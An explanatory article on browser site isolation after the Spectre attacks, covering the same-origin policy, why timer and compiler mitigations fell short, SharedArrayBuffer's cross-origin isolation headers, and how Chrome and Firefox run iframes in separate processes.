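# Browser site isolation after Spectre and the engineering that absorbed its costs

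## What kept websites apart in a browser, and what did Spectre change?

Site isolation is a browser design in which pages from different websites run in separate operating-system processes. A process is a running program whose memory the operating system keeps other programs from reading. Google switched site isolation on for nearly all desktop users of its Chrome browser in 2018, and Mozilla did the same for Firefox at the end of 2021. Both companies presented it as a defence against Spectre, a family of attacks that became public in January 2018. Spectre attacks infer secret memory contents from traces a processor leaves when it works ahead of the program it is running. Google's engineers had started working on site isolation years before Spectre became public, to defend against a different attack.

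Browsers need to keep websites apart because most web pages contain programs, written in JavaScript, that the browser downloads and runs as soon as the page opens. Someone with a bank's page in one tab and an unfamiliar page in another is therefore running code from both at once. Meanwhile, the browser holds the user's bank account details and login cookies, the small pieces of data that let a site recognise a returning user.

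### Origins, sites and the same-origin policy

The same-origin policy is supposed to keep the unfamiliar page away from the bank's data. It forbids a page from one origin to read the content of another without permission. An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme, full host name and port.

The policy restricts reading content from another origin much more than embedding it. Pages routinely contain iframes, which are web pages embedded in other pages, such as advertisements or video players. The web.dev developer guide *same origin policy* explains that browsers generally let a page embed material from another origin but block it from reading that material. A news page can display a video player from another origin, but the news page's JavaScript cannot read the player's contents. The policy also mostly allows pages to send data to other origins. *Same Origin Policy*, from the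 W3C, the web's main standards body, points out that a ban on sending would prevent sites from linking to each other, which would make the web impossible.

A site consists of a scheme and a registered domain, and it can contain many origins. web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"* uses the address `https://www.example.com:443/foo` as an example. The scheme (`https`), host name (`www.example.com`) and port (443) make up the origin, `https://www.example.com:443`. The site is `https://example.com`. The path, `/foo`, is part of neither. Other addresses compare with this one as follows.

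| Address | Same origin? | Same site? |
|---|---|---|
| `https://www.example.com` | Yes (443 is the usual port for https) | Yes |
| `https://login.example.com:443` | No, different host name | Yes |
| `https://www.example.com:80` | No, different port | Yes |
| `http://www.example.com:443` | No, different scheme | No, different scheme |
| `https://www.evil.com:443` | No, different host name | No, different domain |

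Browsers use a public list of domain endings to find the registered domain in an address, because no formula works for every address. Under `.com`, the registered domain is the last two parts of the host name. But unrelated people can register names under `.co.jp` or publish pages under `.github.io`, so the list includes those endings, and `a.github.io` and `b.github.io` count as two sites.

### One process, many sites

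Browsers of the late 1990s ran everything in a single process, so a crash on one page took down all the others. By the late 2000s browser makers had begun to split the browser into several processes. A privileged browser process (the parent process in Firefox) coordinates the others and controls access to files, cookies and passwords. Low-privilege renderer processes (content processes in Firefox) run web pages' code and draw the pages. A renderer process cannot write to the disk, so it can save a download only through the browser process. An attacker who took over a renderer process through a bug would still need a way past the browser process to install malware.

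That division protected the computer from the web but did much less to protect one website from another. *The Multi-Principal OS Construction of the Gazelle Web Browser* (Wang, Grier and colleagues, 2009) had already criticized browser security for assuming that people kept their valuables on their own machines, when much of what they valued had moved online.

The problem was that pages from different sites could share a renderer process. In *Introducing Firefox’s new Site Isolation Security Architecture*, Mozilla engineer Anny Gakhokidze described Firefox as it stood in April 2021, before site isolation reached ordinary users. The browser launched a fixed pool of eight processes for web content and spread the open pages among them. With nine sites open, at least two had to share a process, but sharing could begin with far fewer. In Gakhokidze's example, a user has four tabs open, and `my-bank.com`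 and `attacker.com` both land in process 3.

Chrome had no such small fixed pool, but its pages also shared processes. Reis and Gribble reported in *Isolating Web Programs in Modern Browser Architectures* (2009) that Chrome usually created up to 20 renderer processes and then reused them. An iframe always ran in the same process as the page containing it, even if it came from a different site. Pop-up windows typically shared a process with the page that opened them, and still did in 2018, according to Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018). A malicious page could therefore bring a victim's site into its own process by loading it in an iframe or pop-up, without waiting for Chrome to put the two together by chance.

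Inside a shared process, software alone enforced the same-origin policy. The browser keeps each page as a tree of objects, and JavaScript can reach those objects only through a component that refuses access if the two pages' origins differ. JavaScript also can't request an arbitrary memory address, and its engine checks that a program reading from a list stays within the list. The bank's data and the attacker's code sat in the same memory, which was supposed to be safe if these checks had no bugs.

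### How Spectre gets around a correct check

Fetching a value from main memory can take a processor several hundred clock cycles. Instead of waiting, a modern processor uses speculative execution: it predicts what the program will do once the value arrives, saves a checkpoint and continues along the predicted path. If the prediction is right, the processor keeps the work and saves time. Otherwise it discards the work and resumes from the checkpoint, so the program's results are unaffected. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) notes that people had therefore assumed mistaken speculation to be harmless.

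Processors keep copies of recently used memory in a cache, a small store that is much faster than main memory. Returning to the checkpoint does not undo changes to the cache.

Suppose a program checks that an entry's number falls within a list before reading the entry. The attacker first runs the check repeatedly with valid numbers, so that the processor comes to predict that it will pass. Then the attacker supplies a number far outside the list. While the processor waits for the data it needs to complete the check, it acts on its prediction and reads whatever is at the forbidden location, such as one character of a password. Before the check finishes, it also uses that character to choose which of 256 other locations to load, one for each value the character could have. When the check fails, the processor discards its results, so the program never sees the character directly. But the location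 the processor loaded is still in the cache, and the other 255 are not. The attacker times a read from each location, and the fastest read reveals the character. Repeating this with other numbers reveals the rest of the memory one byte at a time.

An attacker can do this without installing software, because a browser translates JavaScript into machine code and the processor speculates on that code as it does on any other. The attacker's page can supply both the check and the instructions that follow it, and in early 2018 it could also measure time precisely enough to tell a cached read from an uncached one. Kocher and colleagues wrote a JavaScript program that read data from the memory of the process it ran in.

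The attack did not require a bug in the browser either. The checks on the list and on origins both worked correctly. The leak came from speculative work that the processor had discarded, so browser makers had no faulty line of code to repair. A fix in the processors themselves was also a distant prospect. Kocher and colleagues confirmed the attack on several generations of Intel processors, on AMD's Ryzen, and on ARM-based phone processors from Samsung and Qualcomm, all of which speculate because it makes them faster.

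A related attack, Meltdown, became public at the same time. It let an ordinary program read the memory of the operating system's core on affected processors, and operating-system makers could respond by moving that memory out of the program's reach. Browser makers had no equally direct fix for Spectre. They promptly made their clocks less precise and altered their JavaScript compilers, but the compiler engineers did not come to trust the result. Drawing on their work on Chrome's JavaScript engine, McIlroy and colleagues concluded in *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) that Spectre-type flaws on current hardware defeat every confidentiality guarantee that a programming language enforces. They found that untrusted code could be written to read all the memory of the process it runs in. Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because it went against their own defensive work.

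If code can read everything in its process, a browser can protect other sites' data only by keeping it out of that process. The browser then relies on the operating system's boundary between processes, which is stronger than a check inside a program but can still be attacked. Kocher and colleagues also used Spectre from an ordinary program, rather than a web page, to read the memory of a separate program. Chrome's engineers assumed the process boundary would hold and left its defence to the makers of processors and operating systems. They considered attacks inside one process the more practical threat because the attacker has a large degree of control over what that process does.

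### Two kinds of attacker

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019), the Chrome team's main account of the project, defines two attackers who try to steal data across the boundary between sites. Both start by luring the user to a page they control.

The *memory disclosure attacker* can use Spectre to read anything in a renderer process's memory but cannot take over the process. The *renderer exploit attacker* uses a bug in the renderer's own code to get past its security checks and, in the worst case, run any code inside the process. This attacker can read the same memory and can also make the renderer send forged messages to the browser process, such as a request for the bank's cookies or saved passwords that appears to come from the bank's page.

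A browser can protect other sites' data from an attacker who only reads memory by keeping that data out of the attacker's process. An attacker who controls the renderer process can also lie about which site the process is for, so the browser process must keep its own record of each renderer process's site and refuse any request that doesn't match.

Reis and colleagues regard the memory disclosure attacker as the more persistent threat, though it is the weaker of the two. Oskov and Reis, in *Site Isolation*, a set of slides on the same project, summarize the attack as "No bugs in browser required." A browser maker can fix the bug that let someone take over a renderer, but not speculation, which is a property of the hardware that processor makers have good reason to keep.

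### From research browsers to Firefox 95

The idea of giving each website its own process is about a decade older than Spectre. Several research browsers tried it, including OP (2008), Microsoft Research's Gazelle (2009) and IBOS (2010). Their designers wanted a small core, modelled on an operating system, to control the protection of websites from one another. Wang and colleagues noted that no browser at the time gave such a core exclusive control of that protection. The prototypes drew their boundaries around origins. According to Reis and colleagues, who were describing work they had improved on, none of the prototypes could handle the whole of the existing web. Alexander Moshchuk worked on Gazelle and later on Chrome's site isolation.

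Charles Reis built a multi-process browser prototype at the University of Washington in 2007. He joined the Chrome team as an intern in 2008, when Chrome launched with separate renderer processes. The 2009 paper by Reis and Gribble proposed isolating pages by site, because a page could change its own origin while running by removing the front part of its host name, as far as the registered domain. Two pages that start with different origins can therefore gain permission to read each other, but only if they belong to the same site. Reis and Gribble aimed for robustness, to keep a page that crashed or used too much memory from disrupting other pages, and left secure isolation to future work.

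Chrome's project to isolate sites for security began in 2013, when Google split its rendering engine, Blink, from WebKit, which Chrome had used until then. The team had in mind an attacker who takes over a renderer. The first part to reach users, in 2017, separated web pages from browser extensions, which have more privileges than pages.

In the same year Jann Horn, of Google's security research team Project Zero, found that speculative execution leaked memory. According to Horn (2018), the problem was reported to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017. Kocher and colleagues independently reached overlapping results. The industry worked on countermeasures in secret for about half a year before the findings became public in January 2018. Site isolation already moved other sites' data out of an attacker's process, and Spectre brought its deadline forward. In a guest lecture, *Chrome Security / Site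 Isolation & Spectre*, Reis (2019) summed up the effect on the team as "Hurry up and get it ready".

Chrome 67 shipped with site isolation in May 2018, and by July Google had enabled it for 99 percent of desktop users, holding back the last 1 percent to monitor and improve performance. Chrome's engineers had already been working on it for five years, so the few months between Spectre's disclosure and the launch understate how long such a change takes. Most of the rest of the industry learned of the problem in 2017 or 2018.

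Mozilla's version of site isolation, a multi-year project called Fission, began to reach ordinary users with Firefox 94 on 2 November 2021 (Mozilla, *Firefox Release Notes*, 2021). Mozilla enabled it for everyone on Firefox 95, released on 7 December, about three and a half years after Chrome 67.

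## Why were quicker defences against Spectre not enough?

Chrome's engineers needed five years to build site isolation, and in early 2018 browser makers wanted defences they could release at once. They targeted two steps of the Spectre attack that looked easy to disrupt. The attacker has to time reads from memory, so browser makers made the clocks available to web pages less exact. The attacker also relies on machine code that the browser's compiler produces from JavaScript, so browser makers changed the compiler. Neither change stopped the attack. The less exact clocks disrupted web applications that people were using, and the compiler changes made programs slower.

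### Coarser clocks

Web pages read the time through a browser function called `performance.now`. Reis and colleagues recount that most major browsers cut its precision to 20 microseconds or even 1 millisecond and added jitter, or small random errors, to the reported time. These browsers also switched off SharedArrayBuffer, which lets a page's threads (parts of its program that run at the same time) work on the same block of memory. Without it, threads have to send each other copies of their data.

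A programmer can build a clock from SharedArrayBuffer, which lets threads share memory. One thread repeatedly adds 1 to a number in the shared memory, as fast as it can. Another thread reads the number before and after the event it is timing, and the difference gives the elapsed time in very short ticks. Chrome's engineers could not degrade this clock without badly affecting legitimate programs, according to Chrome for Developers' *SharedArrayBuffer updates in Android Chrome 88 and Desktop Chrome 92*. They therefore disabled the feature in January 2018, six months after introducing it.

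Demanding applications suffered most. Reis and colleagues give the example of AutoCAD, a technical drawing program whose web version relied on shared memory. W3C TAG's *Document-Isolation-Policy* (2024), a request to the W3C's architecture reviewers, estimates that SharedArrayBuffer could improve computation time by about 40 percent. Even if developers could rewrite an application to work without the feature, it might run much more slowly.

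In *Spectre is here to stay*, McIlroy and colleagues explain why a less precise clock only slows the attacker. A processor can give the same correct results from many different internal states, such as different cache contents. Designers add caches and predictors because some of those states make programs run faster, so a program that can measure time can learn something about the internal state. This holds for any processor with such optimizations.

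The time differences are tiny. In the paper's example, a 3-gigahertz processor needs 3 cycles to read from its fastest cache and 12 to read from the next one. The 9-cycle difference lasts 3 nanoseconds, which is too short for a clock that ticks every 1,000 nanoseconds to measure. But the attacker can repeat the whole operation, setting up the cache the same way each time, and read the clock only at the end. After about 330 repetitions, the differences add up to a full tick.

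McIlroy and colleagues call this amplification. If each repetition adds a difference of δ and the clock can be wrong by at most B, the attacker needs roughly B/δ repetitions. With the same 3-nanosecond difference, a 20-microsecond clock requires about 6,700 repetitions and a 1-millisecond clock about 330,000. Jitter of limited size only increases B, and errors without a limit would make the clock useless to everyone.

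A processor could in theory hide the timing difference by waiting after each fast read for as long as the cache had saved, but then the cache would bring no benefit. Designers could also make an optimization stop after a certain number of repetitions, but it would lose most of its value because it would save the same small amount of time however long a program ran.

McIlroy and colleagues also measured how much the clock mattered. Their C++ attack program, with a precise clock, read more than 1,000 bytes per second with 99.99 percent accuracy. Their JavaScript version, with a coarse clock, read a little over 10 bytes per second. At 10 bytes per second, an attacker would need more than a day to copy a megabyte, but less than two seconds to copy a 16-character password after finding it in memory. Outside Google, Aleph Security (2018) also got past the browsers' timer changes, though its attack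 became much slower.

### Compiler changes

The engineers of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, could make its compiler insert instructions into a page's machine code. The crudest was a speculation barrier, which makes the processor wait instead of running ahead. On Intel processors, they placed a barrier called `LFENCE` at every branch, the point where a program chooses between two paths. This slowed the JavaScript benchmark Octane by a factor of 2.8, and some parts of it by a factor of 5. Intel had also designed `LFENCE` to hold back memory reads, not all speculation, and outsiders could not inspect what else the processor kept doing.

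Index masking lets the processor run ahead but makes the result harmless. In the earlier example, a program checks an entry's number before reading from a list. The compiler adds a step that turns the outcome of the check into 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, then multiplies the entry's number by it. A valid number stays the same, while a number outside the list becomes 0. If the processor wrongly predicts that the check will pass, it therefore reads the first entry of the list, which the program is allowed to see. This works because the processor predicts the outcome of a branch but has to calculate the result of a multiplication. Octane ran 10 percent slower with masking.

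Besides checking lists, a JavaScript engine checks what type of object it is handling. An attacker can get the processor to run past that check and treat an ordinary number as a memory address. Pointer poisoning covers these cases too. The compiler reserves a register, a small storage slot inside the processor, for a value that is 1 while the program is on the path its checks call for and becomes 0 if the processor takes the wrong path. The compiled code multiplies the address of every memory read by this value, so a read on the wrong path goes to address 0, which holds nothing secret. McIlroy and colleagues sketched a proof that this stops attacks on ordinary checks in their simplified model of a processor. Pointer poisoning slowed the Octane benchmark by 19 percent.

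Some of these protections reached users in Chrome 64 to 67. V8's *Untrusted code mitigations*, a guide for developers who build V8 into their own products, reports that the released masking caused almost no slowdown on Speedometer, a benchmark that imitates ordinary web applications, but a slowdown of up to 15 percent on heavy computation. Web developers kept every feature they had, so the only overhead was extra computation.

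Google's engineers could probably have accepted a 15 percent slowdown for a complete defence, but masking and poisoning protect only the code that contains them. In one form of Spectre, the attacker trains the processor to jump to an arbitrary place in the program, bypassing the added instructions. The defence against this form slowed Octane by a factor of 1.5 and worked only on Intel processors.

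In another form, called variant 4, the processor wrongly predicts that a read does not depend on a write still in progress, and so reads the old value. No check has to fail. If a program has just replaced a number chosen by the attacker with the address of an object, the processor may briefly use the attacker's number as the address. "Variant 4 defeats everything we could think of", McIlroy and colleagues wrote. Blocking just one version of it would have required redesigning the part of the compiler that generates machine code, which might have taken years, with no guarantee of success. The browser's millions of lines of C++ would also have needed protection. But variant 4 was hard to exploit, and the team could raise the reliability of its attack only from 0.01 percent to 20 percent.

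The protections were also easy to remove by accident. A mask changes nothing when a program runs correctly, so a compiler may remove it as unnecessary. One V8 engineer unknowingly removed Spectre protections this way by adding an optimization.

In a retrospective quoted in AskWoody's *Google's JavaScript team*, the V8 team wrote that its research into attacks had progressed much faster than its research into defences. The team considered the effort disproportionate to the threat and feared that the code's growing complexity might give attackers new openings.

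The case against coarse clocks is stronger than the case against compiler changes, because amplification works with any reasonably steady clock and any optimization that a program can trigger repeatedly. The case against compiler changes rests on one experienced team's judgement of how much work it could do, on processors whose makers keep the details secret, and a better technique could in principle overturn it. Google still stood by the team's judgement in 2021 (Röttger and Janc, 2021). Mozilla, which had also made Firefox's timers coarser and disabled features that could be used as timers, described the industry's first countermeasures as temporary and said that only separate processes gave the protection it needed.

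### What Chrome could undo

In 2018 the *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, called site isolation the best and most direct defence available. Site isolation keeps other sites' data out of the attacker's process, so Chrome's engineers no longer needed to hide the time from the attacker's code or stop the processor from executing it speculatively.

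Chrome therefore restored precise timers and SharedArrayBuffer and removed the compiler protections where site isolation was on. SharedArrayBuffer returned to desktop computers in Chrome 68 in July 2018, half a year after Google had disabled it. V8 now leaves masking off by default on platforms where the surrounding application is expected to separate processes. Desktop users regained the lost function and speed, but Chrome used 9 to 13 percent more memory. The extra processes required too many resources for Chrome on Android, so SharedArrayBuffer stayed off there.

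### The condition on SharedArrayBuffer

Even with separate processes, some data from other sites could still enter a page's process. A page can include images, scripts and style sheets from other sites, which the browser requests with the user's login cookies and loads into the page's own process. Chrome blocked many files that a page had no legitimate way to use, such as a bank's account data requested as if it were an image. But a real image or script can contain private information, and an attacker who guesses its address can load it. Chrome for Developers called this unusual but possible.

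The people who write web standards responded with an exchange. A page may use SharedArrayBuffer if it gives up the ability to bring other origins' content into its process without their consent. It does so through two headers, which are instructions that a web server sends along with a page:

- Cross-Origin-Embedder-Policy (COEP) makes the browser refuse content from another origin unless that origin has agreed, in a header of its own, to its use elsewhere.
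- Cross-Origin-Opener-Policy (COOP) cuts the page's connection to windows from other origins, so that the browser can run them in a different process.

Browser makers call a page that meets both conditions "cross-origin isolated". The term describes an individual page whose developer has opted in, whereas site isolation applies to every page in the browser.

| Browser | SharedArrayBuffer disabled | Restored | Headers required |
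|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on desktop | January 2018 | July 2018 (Chrome 68) | From Chrome 92, in 2021 |
| Chrome on Android | January 2018 | January 2021 (Chrome 88) | From its return |
| Firefox | January 2018 | July 2020 (Firefox 79) | From its return |

Firefox restored the feature 17 months before Mozilla turned on site isolation for everyone. It could because the headers required consent for everything inside the page, including iframes, so Firefox only had to keep that page separate from other windows. Apple's engineers added the same condition to WebKit, Safari's engine.

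Chrome already had site isolation on desktop, but Google adopted the condition there too, partly to match the other browsers and partly to deal with the images and scripts that site isolation let through. *Intent to Ship* (Vahl, 2020) planned the change for Chrome 91, but it arrived in Chrome 92.

The condition is hard for developers to meet because they depend on other companies. If an advertising network or a video service does not send the right headers, its content disappears from the page. COOP also breaks the pop-up windows that many sites use for payment or for logging in with an account from another company, according to http.dev's *Document-Isolation-Policy*. Developers therefore have to choose between shared memory and some of the page's existing features.

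Google let desktop sites that were not ready apply for a temporary exemption, which it extended several times. It extended the exemption to Chrome 124 because it was still working on easier rules, according to Chrome for Developers' *The deprecation trial for SharedArrayBuffer on desktop Chrome is extended*. Complex applications still could not comply because every page they embedded also had to send COEP. By the time Chromium's *Intent to Extend Reverse Origin Trial* proposed an extension until Chrome 131, use of SharedArrayBuffer without the headers had fallen to about 0.08 percent of page loads.

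The remaining users included Google itself. Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment* (2025) requested another extension, to Chrome 146, because Google Earth had not finished the change four years after the rule took effect. In April 2026 an outside developer replied that Chrome's public listing now gave version 149 as the endpoint, and that about a fifth of their company's clients had still not made the necessary changes.

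The easier rules arrived in Chrome 137. *Document Isolation Policy* (Lamy, 2025) describes a single header that applies to one document and places no requirements on the pages embedded in it. Chrome can offer this because it runs the document in a separate process from those pages. Images and scripts from other origins still need consent, but if they lack it, the browser can request them without the user's cookies, so the other site sends back nothing based on the user's login. Gmail, Google Meet and Zoom tried the new header. According to Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2025), they had found COOP and COEP impossible to adopt but now considered cross-origin isolation achievable with more work.

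Other browser makers have not adopted the header. By the time Google announced the launch in April 2025, Apple's WebKit team had objected to an early version, and Mozilla had not taken a position. That version would have withheld SharedArrayBuffer from very cheap Android phones. Google dropped that restriction, and in January 2026 it planned to bring the header to Android with Chrome 146.

The developers of WordPress, the publishing software, tried COOP and COEP in its editor and found that they broke embedded content. For version 7.0 they switched to the new header in Chrome and other browsers built on Chromium 137 or later, according to adamsilverstein's *Media*. They left cross-origin isolation out in browsers that do not support the header, so the editor still shows embedded content there but cannot use SharedArrayBuffer.

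## How can one web page run in several processes?

Chrome's engineers could remove the compiler protections only after they found a way to run an iframe in a different process from the page around it. They call this an out-of-process iframe. Users and websites were not supposed to notice the change, so the iframe still has to scroll with the page, appear when the page is printed, and exchange messages with the page's scripts.

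Reis and colleagues describe out-of-process iframes as the largest and most disruptive part of the project. A frame is a slot that holds one document. The page fills the top frame, and each iframe adds another, which can contain frames of its own. Most of the widely used rendering engines, which turn a page's code into a picture, date from when browsers ran in a single process, and much of their code relied on being able to go through every frame of a page in its own memory.

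Reis and colleagues explain the design with a page from `a.com` that embeds one iframe from `a.com` and one from `b.com`. The `b.com` iframe embeds another document from `a.com`. The page has four documents from two sites, so Chrome needs two renderer processes, A and B.

| Frame | Embedded in | Process A (for `a.com`) | Process B (for `b.com`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a.com/1` | Nothing (it is the page itself) | Document | Proxy |
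| `a.com/2` | `a.com/1` | Document | Proxy |
| `b.com/3` | `a.com/1` | Proxy | Document |
| `a.com/4` | `b.com/3` | Document | Proxy |

### One tree of frames, several copies

The browser process keeps the complete tree of frames and records which site's document is in each one. It uses this record to decide which renderer process should run each frame and what data that process may receive.

Each renderer process also has a copy of the whole tree. The copy holds the full document for every frame the process runs and a proxy, a small placeholder object, for every other frame. The same-origin policy lets a script do a few things to a frame from another origin: find it in the tree, send it a message, move the keyboard focus to it, or navigate it to a new address. A proxy supports these actions without containing any page content that an attacker could steal.

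The three `a.com` documents have to share a process because their scripts can read and change one another's content directly. If they ran in separate processes, two scripts could change the same object at the same moment, or each could wait forever for the other, according to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*. The requirement also applies across connected windows, so if a page opens a pop-up and contains an iframe from the pop-up's origin, the iframe runs in the pop-up's process rather than the surrounding page's, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*. An `a.com` page in an unrelated tab can have its own process.

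A page with *f* frames spread over *p* processes needs *f* × (*p* − 1) proxies. The example page needs four, while a page with 20 frames from 10 sites would need 180. Before out-of-process iframes, Chrome needed placeholders only for whole tabs, and most groups of connected windows have just one or two tabs, according to Chromium's *Out-of-Process iframes (OOPIFs)*. Because a page could now need many proxies, Chrome's engineers kept each one small, without a document, a drawing surface or a full JavaScript environment.

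### The path of a message

Pages from different origins can communicate through a browser function called `postMessage`. Suppose that a script in `a.com/2` makes this call:

`window.parent.frames["b"].postMessage("msg", "b.com")`

The first part of the call finds the frame, `"msg"` is the message, and `"b.com"` restricts delivery to a document from `b.com`. Chrome handles it in four steps.

1. In process A, the script goes up from `a.com/2` to its parent, `a.com/1`, and down to the child frame named "b". It does this entirely within process A's copy of the tree.
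2. The frame named "b" is a proxy in process A, so process A sends the message to the browser process.
3. The browser process looks up which document is now in that frame and forwards the message to process B.
4. Process B delivers the message to the `b.com` document.

The script cannot continue until Chrome finds the frame, so this step has to happen immediately. Delivering the message can take longer because `postMessage` does not return an answer to the sender.

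The browser process, which relays the message, also checks that the sender's process is allowed to act for the origin named as the source and that the receiving process belongs to the site the sender specified. An attacker who has taken over process A therefore can't make a message appear to come from a bank.

Scripts can keep using a reference to a frame after the frame moves to another site. According to a comment in Chromium's code, proxies exist partly to allow this. If the frame named "b" moves to `c.com`, the proxy stays in process A, and the browser process directs later calls to the process for `c.com`.

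The first step works only if process A has the frame's name, even though process B runs the frame. The browser process therefore copies a little information about each frame, including its name and sandbox flags, to all of the frame's proxies and updates the copies when the information changes. Sandbox flags are restrictions that a page can place on an iframe, such as a ban on opening windows.

An attacker who can read process A's memory can read these copies too, so they must not contain anything private. Chrome's engineers left out full URLs because the part after the host name can be sensitive. A password-reset link, for example, may contain the code that authorizes the reset. Other processes can still see a frame's origin, which Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* attributes to legacy reasons. The attacker can therefore learn that the page contains something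 from `b.com`, but not which of `b.com`'s pages it is.

### Moving to another site

When a user follows a link in the `b.com` frame to `c.com`, Chrome has to move that frame to a different process while the rest of the page keeps running. It can't do so as soon as the user clicks. The old document may contain a script that warns about unsaved work, and the user may decide to stay. The server may respond with a file to download or with status code 204, which means there is no content to show, and in either case the old document has to remain on the screen. The server may also redirect the request to a third site, which needs yet another process.

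The browser process therefore delays the switch. It lets the old document run its warning script, sends the request and waits until the response turns out to be a new document. It switches when the new site's process starts rendering the page. Renderer processes used to intercept navigations and decide whether to involve the browser process. According to Chromium, the browser process intercepts all navigations in the new design. Chromium also describes a later design, RenderDocument, which gives every new document a new frame object, even when the site stays the same.

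The back button was harder to adapt. Each entry in a tab's history covers all the frames on the page, and it can include text that the user typed into a form but never submitted. According to *Design Doc* (Reis, 2014), Chrome's renderer process at the time packed the state of every frame into one block of data, which the browser process stored without reading its contents. When the user went back, the browser process returned the whole block to a single renderer process. With out-of-process iframes, that would have put text from a `b.com` form into process A.

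Reis proposed giving each frame a separate history, kept in the browser process. Each entry in the tab's history then points to one item in each frame's history. When the user goes back, the browser process sends each frame's saved state only to the process for that frame's site. If the restored page creates an iframe, the page's renderer process requests instructions from the browser process on how to fill it. The browser process can send the saved state, an instruction to create a proxy if another process will run the frame, or an instruction to load the iframe's address if there is no record of the frame.

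The new design also fixed an old bug. Chrome used to copy the surrounding page's state into a new history entry whenever an iframe moved to a new document. If the page then changed its own address, Chrome updated only the newest copy, and pressing the back button brought back the old address. In the new design, both entries point to the same item, so the change applies to both.

Other parts of the old history code were harder to move. Suppose the user presses the forward button to return to page B just as the current page moves to page C. Moving to C deletes B from the forward history. If the renderer process loads B anyway, the address bar can show C's address above B's content. Chrome's renderer had prevented this by tracking deleted entries. But once several processes share a page, none of them has a record of every navigation, so the browser process has to handle the conflict. Reis called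 this probably the riskiest part of the first stage of the work.

### Drawing the page and routing clicks

Each renderer process lays out and draws its own frames. For a frame in another process, it has little more than the size of the space to leave. A separate process, called Viz in current versions of Chrome, combines the pieces into one picture. A renderer process cannot safely do this because, according to Chromium's design notes, a program that combines images can also read their pixels. If process A combined them, an attacker who controlled it could read an account balance displayed in the `b.com` frame.

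Chrome's engineers call each piece a surface. The documents `a.com/1` and `a.com/2` are next to each other in the tree and come from the same site, so process A draws them on one surface, which leaves Viz fewer surfaces to combine. Process B draws `b.com/3` on a second surface. Process A also draws `a.com/4`, but on a third surface, because that document is inside `b.com/3`. The `b.com` page can blur, rotate or partly cover it, and process A doesn't have the information to reproduce those effects. *Key data structures in RenderingNG* (Harrelson, Cheng and colleagues) describes the same arrangement.

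The pieces must also be drawn for the same window size. When the user resizes the window, the new size goes to the top frame's surface first and then down to the others, and some processes finish redrawing before others. Viz therefore waits until every piece carries a marker for the new size before combining them.

Reis and colleagues write that moving images from other sites out of the page's process would have added a great deal of complexity and many more surfaces. They left it to website owners to prevent other sites from including private images.

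Clicks travel in the opposite direction. Harrelson's *RenderingNG architecture* describes a click on a link inside an iframe from another site. The browser process receives the click and uses the positions of the surfaces to estimate which frame the user clicked. It sends the click to that frame's renderer process, which finds the exact link and runs any scripts attached to it.

The positions of the frames don't always determine which one should receive a click. For example, a page can make an iframe transparent to clicks, so that they reach whatever is underneath. The browser process then sends only the click's coordinates to the renderer process of the surrounding page, which replies with the frame that should receive it. Chrome uses this slower method only for mouse and touch input, since keystrokes go to whichever frame has the focus. Chromium's current code still includes this method.

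### Why find-in-page needed a rewrite

Almost every browser feature that worked with the whole tree of frames needed changes. For find-in-page, the renderer process used to search each frame in turn for a word. On the example page, that code would now find three documents and a proxy with no text to search.

The browser process therefore has to run the search. In Chromium (2016), a component called FindRequestManager sends the word to each frame, keeps a list of frames that have not yet replied and adds up the matches. Suppose the four frames contain 3, 2, 4 and 1 matches, in the order of the table. The search box should show 10 matches. If the user is looking at the third match in `b.com/3`, process B can report only that it is the third in its own document. The browser process adds the five matches from the earlier frames and displays the match as number 8 of 10. When the user presses "next"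 after the last match in `b.com/3`, the browser process has to send the request to `a.com/4` in process A.

During a search, frames can also appear, disappear or load new content, and a renderer process can crash or stop responding. Replies to an old search may still arrive after the user starts a new one, so each request has a number that lets the browser process recognize and ignore late replies. The browser process must also hide each renderer process's results from the others. Otherwise, an attacker in process B could learn whether a word appears in `a.com`'s documents.

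The Chromium contributor paulmeyer first moved the search code from the object for a whole tab to the object for a single frame, then completed the new version of find-in-page in *Multi-Process Find-in-Page*. Paulmeyer later extended the search to PDF files embedded in pages, which Chrome had long been unable to search, in *Enable find-in-page across GuestViews*. Firefox needed a similar design. Its parent process also collects all the frames on a page and sends the search to each, according to the source code indexed on Searchfox.

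Reis and colleagues list 31 mostly separate features that needed updating, and their list is incomplete. To print a page, Chrome has to combine output from several processes. Screen readers need a description of the whole page, and the Tab key has to move focus from a link in one process to a link in another. Developer tools have to show all the frames together. The code for saving a page to disk had collected every frame from one process, and the drag-and-drop code had relied on the top frame always being in its own process. According to a status report on Chromium's *Project Page*, engineers were working on fullscreen mode, find-in-page, zoom and text input at the same time, and had just added and then removed tests for find-in-page.

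### Locking a process to a site

Chrome's browser process records the site of each renderer process, and Chrome's engineers call this record a lock. It is the defence against an attacker who has taken over a renderer and forges requests. The browser process assigns the lock before the renderer process loads any web content. Once a process has a lock for a particular site, the lock cannot change, even if the process crashes and Chrome restarts it.

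The browser process uses the lock in several ways. When a message from a renderer process names an origin, the browser process checks that the origin belongs to the locked site. For cookies, it gives the renderer process a communication channel that covers only its own site, so process A cannot even request `b.com`'s cookies. When a page requests microphone access, the browser process looks up the page's origin in its own records instead of relying on what the renderer process reports.

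If a renderer process requests another site's data anyway, the browser process can terminate it. This is unlikely to affect legitimate pages. The renderer's own code normally blocks such a request before sending it, so one that reaches the browser process indicates that an attacker has taken over the renderer or that it is malfunctioning. The browser process can also record the event in the system log for a company's security staff to investigate.

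Chrome keeps some data out of every renderer process. Websites can mark a login cookie as HttpOnly so that scripts may not read it, and Chrome no longer sends such cookies to renderer processes. Chrome's network code also runs outside these processes, so it can filter responses from other sites before they reach a renderer. Browser features must also avoid sending data to a page's process too early. For example, Chrome can offer to fill in a saved credit card number, but the process should not receive the number until the user accepts.

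The browser process makes an exception for developer tools. They can read any data on a page and run code in any of its frames, so restricting them by site would provide no real protection. Chromium instead trusts the process that displays the tools and never runs ordinary web pages in it.

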